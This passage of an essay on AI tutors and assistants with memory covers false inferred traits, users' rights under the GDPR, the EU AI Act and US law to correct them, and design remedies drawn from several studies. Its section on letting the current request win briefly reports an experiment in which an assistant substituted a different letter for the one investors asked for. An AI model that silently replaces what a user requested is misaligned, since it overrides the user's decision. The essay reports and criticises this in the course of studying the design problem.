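Research on schools suggests that if correction depends on someone asking for it, people who know how the system works are likely to benefit most. In the early 1990s, the sociologist Elizabeth Useem interviewed mothers about how schools placed their children in mathematics groups. Mothers with more education knew more about the system, had better contacts with other parents and were more willing to intervene. Such parents can correct a placement that is too low, but they can also get a child into a higher group that she isn't ready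 for.

Disputes over special education follow a similar pattern. The US Government Accountability Office examined five states in 2019 and found that very high-income school districts were generally more likely to have formal disputes than very low-income ones. The study compared districts, not individual families, and richer districts may differ in other ways. Still, parents in every district had the same federal rights, so the difference shows that giving people the same legal rights doesn't guarantee they will use them equally.

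Schools may also respond differently to similar evidence. Dutch schools raised recommendations less often for qualifying children from low-income families. Automatic placement avoids part of this problem because parents don't have to request it.

Figures on how often people inspect or edit a chatbot's memory are scarce. In Dash and colleagues' data, 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember, store or forget something. So although only 4 percent of memory entries followed a request, a fair number of users did try to manage their memory occasionally. But we can't tell from this how many had corrected a mistake, because most of the words the researchers searched for concern saving information, and conversation records wouldn't show edits made on the settings page.

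Whether a teenager's profile gets corrected may also depend on their parents. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage some memory controls on a linked teen account. A parent who understands the settings could help fix a bad entry, and if school appeals are a guide, well-educated parents will do so more often.

### Errors that a user can't easily dispute

A memory page shows users what the system has recorded about them, but not what they have missed as a result. Suppose an AI tutor leaves algebra out of a learner's lessons. She can't object unless she knows that others her age are learning it. A pupil in a low school track can compare her homework with a friend's, but someone studying alone sees only the problems the tutor sets. She may even be satisfied with her lessons, because she gets most of the answers right.

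The tutor could reveal the omission by showing her the full syllabus, the part it has planned for her, and the profile entry responsible for any gap. She could then ask for algebra without having to prove her ability.

Correcting an inference can also force someone to reveal private facts. If a tutor records a learner as lazy because she missed two weeks of work, her best answer may be that she was in hospital or that her father had died. Kaneko's simulated users faced this problem when they weren't allowed to state their attributes, and they left almost all the assistant's errors uncorrected.

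The learner can avoid explaining herself by deleting the entry instead of replacing it. All three assistants allow this for at least some of what they remember, but the system may write the entry again from the same evidence. A better control would let her mark a judgement as disputed and stop the tutor from using it until new work settled the question. She would then have to show only what she can do now, without explaining what went wrong before.

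### What the law gives users

Among data protection laws, Europe's most clearly covers inferred traits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the trainee's personal data. "Weak at mathematics" in a named user's profile would almost certainly count as personal data too, even though the system generated it.

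The user can therefore request a copy of the entry, ask the company to correct any inaccuracies, and in some circumstances have the entry erased. She can also require the company to restrict use of a disputed entry while checking it. These rights come close to giving a wrongly labelled learner the control she needs.

The right to correction is harder to apply to a judgement about someone than to a wrong date of birth. In *Nowak*, the court said that a candidate can't use this right to change wrong answers after an exam, because those answers accurately show what the candidate knew at the time. A record that a learner scored "four out of ten on fractions, first week" would likewise be accurate. To correct "weak at mathematics", the learner might have to show that the conclusion was wrong or rested on incomplete evidence.

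Erasure may be simpler where the company relies on the user's consent. Google cites consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and the UK, and users can withdraw it at any time. Google also has a form for requesting corrections to inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, though correcting an answer doesn't necessarily correct the inference behind it.

The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. People can generally contest such a decision and ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. These rules would probably apply if a school let an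 AI tutor's score decide a pupil's track. They probably wouldn't apply to the tutor's choice of one easy fractions problem, although a year of such choices could affect the pupil just as much.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or evaluate learning outcomes in schools and other educational institutions, including when the results steer a student's learning. A school's AI tutor that sets lessons according to its estimate of each pupil fits this description well. A general assistant that someone uses for homework may not, because its developer didn't intend it for those purposes.

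The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can learn the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but they can't use this right to edit a trait the system has inferred. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as education to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until the education rules apply, pupils are unlikely to benefit much from the right to an explanation in practice.

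The Act bans most emotion recognition in schools, but the ban applies to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so it wouldn't stop a study companion like ECNUClaw from inferring low confidence from the words a pupil types.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 lets parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect school records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the record. A profile that a company keeps on a school's behalf may count as a school record, but a learner's own ChatGPT account doesn't. Even for school records, the law is a poor way to contest a judgement of ability, because the US Department of Education says it isn't meant for challenging grades, opinions or substantive decisions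 about a student.

California's privacy law applies to many of the companies behind consumer assistants, but not to public schools. Its definition of personal information includes inferences about a person's "intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes", which describes the learner's entry almost exactly. Californians can ask to see such inferences and to have inaccurate information corrected. The right to delete covers information a business collected from the person, so it may not cover inferences the business made itself.

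From January 2027, businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions about Californians must comply with new rules on notice, access and opting out. In education, these rules cover admission to a programme, the award of qualifications, suspension and expulsion. They apply when the technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement. They probably wouldn't cover an AI tutor that withheld algebra from a learner for a year. The learner would have to rely on her right to correct the entry in her profile, which she could use only if she knew the entry existed.

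## Limiting what a profile may influence

An AI tutor could keep the false entry "weak at mathematics" in a learner's profile and do her little harm, provided it never used the entry to decide what to teach her. Restricting what a profile can affect works even if nobody notices the mistake, but it also makes true entries less useful.

### Telling the assistant what not to assume

Kaneko and colleagues compared several ways to weaken the loop in which an assistant brings up recorded facts and users don't correct them. They tried removing personal details from users' messages before the assistant read them, and from the summaries before the assistant stored them. They also tried leaving the messages and summaries unchanged and instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose any of 24 personal attributes, or ask the user to confirm one, unless the user raised it in that conversation.

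| Condition | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Coherence with earlier conversations (1 to 5) | Attributes inferred correctly | Replies mentioning an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, with the instruction | 4.3 | 4.2 | 53% | 12% |
| Memory, with summaries anonymised | 4.0 | 3.5 | 51% | 39% |
| Memory, with messages anonymised | 3.6 | 3.3 | 49% | 35% |
| Memory, with no remedy | 4.2 | 4.5 | 58% | 54% |
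| No memory | 3.1 | 3.2 | 53% | 31% |

With the instruction, the record revealed no more about users than it did without memory. The assistant kept all of the gain in helpfulness and about three-quarters of the gain in coherence. Anonymising hid more but lost most of the gain in coherence, because the assistant no longer had the details needed to continue earlier conversations. The figures are averages for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the instruction did best on quality in both.

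Kaneko and colleagues were studying privacy, so they judged each remedy by how much the record revealed. The last column is more relevant to self-fulfilling expectations because it counts both replies that name an attribute and replies that tailor advice to it without naming it.

In the researchers' editing experiment, removing only the spoken mentions prevented 8 new disclosures per 1,000 attributes, while removing this silent tailoring as well prevented 21. A tutor that stops saying "since fractions are hard for you" but still sets easy fractions may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

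The instruction would not have helped the learner with the bad first week. It lists age, income and education, but not ability in a subject, and it lets the assistant use whatever the user has "asked for, tried, or preferred". The tutor could still give her easier problems because she had tried fractions and got most of them wrong.

The list also includes disability, which shows a drawback of a broad ban. A blind user might have to mention her disability in every conversation, unless the memory recorded it as a request, such as "asked for answers that work with a screen reader".

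### Choosing which memories to use

An assistant could instead decide for each request whether a memory applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* tests this with RPEval, a benchmark released in January 2026. Each question pairs an everyday request with one or more stored preferences. The model must decide whether to ignore each preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep. A search for related memories will find the preference, but following it would keep her awake.

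People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86 percent of the time. The four models tested did so 6 to 38 percent of the time, although they were instructed to check whether the preference applied. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did so 12 percent of the time. When a request came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly in 73 percent of cases, while no model did so in more than 6 percent. Newer models may do better.

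The researchers also sorted the mistakes in the models' written answers into five types:

- **Filter bubble:** the answer includes only suggestions that fit the preference, when others would also suit the user.
- **Redundant information:** the answer mixes general and preference-based suggestions when the user wants only one kind.
- **Under-personalisation:** the answer leaves out a preference that matters.
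- **Low feasibility:** the preference leads to impractical advice, like lively music at bedtime.
- **Verbose generation:** the answer keeps repeating the preference or other content.

The first two were common, while under-personalisation was rare. Of the five, a filter bubble is most like a tutor that limits what a learner can achieve, because the user never sees what the preference ruled out.

To reduce these errors, the researchers built RP-Reasoner, which works backwards from the user's wording to what she meant. For each possible way of using a preference, the model predicts how she would have phrased the request if she had meant that, and ranks the options by how well the predictions match what she wrote. It also ranks how likely someone with her preferences would be to want each kind of answer, then adds the two rankings and picks the best option overall. This raised GPT-5's rate of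 correctly ignoring a preference from 12 to 50 percent, using about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

RP-Reasoner resolved about 80 percent of the bad cases collected from a large commercial assistant. It handled 83 percent of the individual preferences correctly and got every preference right in 73 percent of the cases. But an ordinary prompt scored 55 and 48 percent on the same two measures, so the improvement is smaller than the 80 percent figure implies.

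Reminding the model to check whether memories were relevant lowered these scores to 24 and 13 percent. Kaneko's instruction may have worked better because it specified what the assistant should leave out, though the two experiments measured different things. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,700 cases, also found that existing methods for correcting overuse of memory helped only a little and often weakened useful personalisation.

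Relevance checks can keep an entry about mathematics out of a science lesson. But even a perfect check wouldn't protect the learner when she asks for a mathematics problem, because "weak at mathematics" is relevant to that request. RPEval also doesn't test whether a stored preference is true. A tutor therefore also needs limits on what a relevant entry may change.

### Changing what teachers do

Schools have tried to limit the harm from low expectations by training teachers. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) summarises a review of 19 such programmes by de Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf. Some programmes changed how teachers behaved towards pupils, some made teachers aware of expectancy effects, and some challenged the beliefs behind low expectations. On average, teachers' expectations rose by 0.38 SD and pupils' achievement by 0.30 SD. Results depended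 on teachers' support for the programme, with no clear difference between types of programme.

The gain in achievement looks too large to have come from higher expectations alone. If raising an expectation by one SD adds 0.1 to 0.2 SD to achievement, raising it by 0.38 SD should add less than 0.08. Most of the gain probably came from better teaching, which helps pupils whatever the teacher believes about them. Some of it may also reflect weak research, since the studies varied greatly in quality.

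The Teacher Expectation Project in New Zealand was one of the larger randomised trials. Rubie-Davies explains in *Teacher Expectation Project*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that teachers learned the methods of colleagues who expect a lot of every pupil. The teachers replaced ability groups with flexible ones, worked on a warmer classroom atmosphere and set goals with pupils. They also watched films of their own lessons to see how their body language might reveal their expectations. The project combined changes in behaviour with awareness and also challenged teachers' beliefs.

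Rubie-Davies reports that pupils of the trained teachers learned 28 percent more mathematics in a year than the control group. Lafuente Martínez (2022), in *Are programmes dealing with teachers’ expectations for their students effective?*, gives the effect as 0.24 SD in mathematics and only 0.04 SD in reading, based on 84 teachers and 2,408 pupils. Because the training changed so much at once, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from treating pupils more equally.

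Another programme in Lafuente Martínez's review tried to correct teachers' judgements more directly. In the Netherlands, 35 teachers predicted how well each pupil would do in mathematics, then saw the pupils' test results and could revise their predictions. They raised their predictions for about a quarter of the pupils. Among low achievers, these pupils made more progress than the others, but among high achievers they made less. The teachers chose whose predictions to raise, so they may have picked low achievers who were already improving.

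A 24-week Swiss programme that worked on behaviour, awareness and beliefs together raised mathematics teachers' expectations of immigrant pupils by 0.22 SD. It changed the expectations that teachers of German had of immigrant pupils, and that both groups had of poorer pupils, by no more than 0.03 SD.

Some teachers limit the influence of their judgements without being trained to. Rubie-Davies and Hattie describe Weinstein's "low differentiating" teachers, who avoid ability groups and teach high and low achievers a very similar curriculum. An AI tutor could likewise keep its estimate of a learner but still teach her the full syllabus. But these teachers also believed that all pupils could improve with support, so their results don't show what a similar curriculum achieves by itself.

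A developer has an advantage over a school here, because a rule built into tutoring software applies to every learner until someone changes it. Teachers may resist a training programme or slip back into old habits, and in one study in Lafuente Martínez's review, the benefits had disappeared a year after the training ended.

### Letting the current request win

One such rule would give the user's current request priority over anything in her profile. A learner could get a hard problem by asking for one, without having to prove her profile wrong. Yang recommends this rule for any permissible request and would use the user's history only as a reason to check or offer advice.

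*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice assistant, describes a fixed order of this kind, with the assistant's core rules first, then the user's explicit request, then her stored preferences. Long-term memory supplies facts, not instructions, and a new statement from the user replaces an older memory. The system also updates its list of user attributes only after evidence from several sessions. This would stop one bad lesson from creating a false trait, but daily lessons during a bad week might still create one.

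Putting the current request first is a drawback for people who want their past decisions to bind them, like the programmer who was pleased that his assistant refused to write complete code. An assistant could allow for this by letting rules that users set for themselves override the current request, but not letting traits it has inferred do so.

A bigger weakness is that learners rarely say how hard they want their work to be. If a learner says "Give me the next problem," the tutor chooses the difficulty and can still base it on the profile. If she asks for easy work, the tutor following the rule assigns the same work it would have assigned because of the false entry.

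The assistant must also do what the user actually asked. In Yang's experiment with investors, 11 of the 60 people who received a substituted letter sent it and then said they still wanted to cancel. Yang therefore recommends that an assistant tell the user about any important change separately from the document and get explicit approval. Similarly, if a learner asks for a hard problem and the tutor thinks a medium one would be better, it should say so and let her choose.

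### Asking before using the past

An assistant could also ask permission before acting on what it remembers. In Yang's experiment, the share of investors who sent their cancellation letter fell from 88.3 percent to 60.7 percent when the assistant asked whether they wanted its view first. The share fell by about as much when the assistant openly objected.

Of the 61 people who were asked, 37 chose to hear the assistant's view and 24 went ahead without it. Afterwards, 68 percent of those who heard it said they wanted to suspend the investment rather than cancel it, compared with 42 percent of those who did not. The advice may have changed some minds, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to ask for it.

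Fewer letters sent isn't necessarily a worse result, because a pause may have spared some people from sending a cancellation they would have regretted. But it also interrupts people who have good reasons for their decision, and being asked can feel like pressure. People rated this assistant's attempts to change their minds at 3.9 or more out of 7, compared with 2.6 for the assistant that complied.

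Yang concludes that assistants should ask such questions only when the stakes are high enough. A tutor that asked before every exercise would be tiresome, but it should ask before leaving algebra out of a learner's course. The wording matters too. "Shall we skip algebra, since you find maths hard?" repeats the label and encourages her to agree with it. The tutor would do better to explain which later topics need algebra and offer her a first lesson.

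### What a tutor's profile could still change

A tutor needs a default for when the learner makes no request and the tutor has no reason to ask. A sensible default would let the profile affect the pace of a lesson, the examples and the amount of help, but not the topics the learner eventually reaches, the hardest problems she gets or whether the tutor corrects her mistakes.

A developer could write this default into the tutor's instructions, but the RPEval results suggest that models don't reliably follow instructions about when to use a memory. A safer design would hide the entry from the part of the software that chooses topics and sets the maximum difficulty. That part could work from the syllabus and the learner's latest answers, and would also need to offer harder problems regularly. The part that writes explanations could still read the profile.

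Under this design, some learners whose low entry is correct would reach topics before they were ready, and the Kenyan trial suggests that weaker pupils can benefit from lessons aimed at their level. The tutor would have to give them extra practice and help without taking the topic away. Nobody appears to have tested such a division in a tutor with persistent memory, so it is unclear how much useful adaptation it would prevent.
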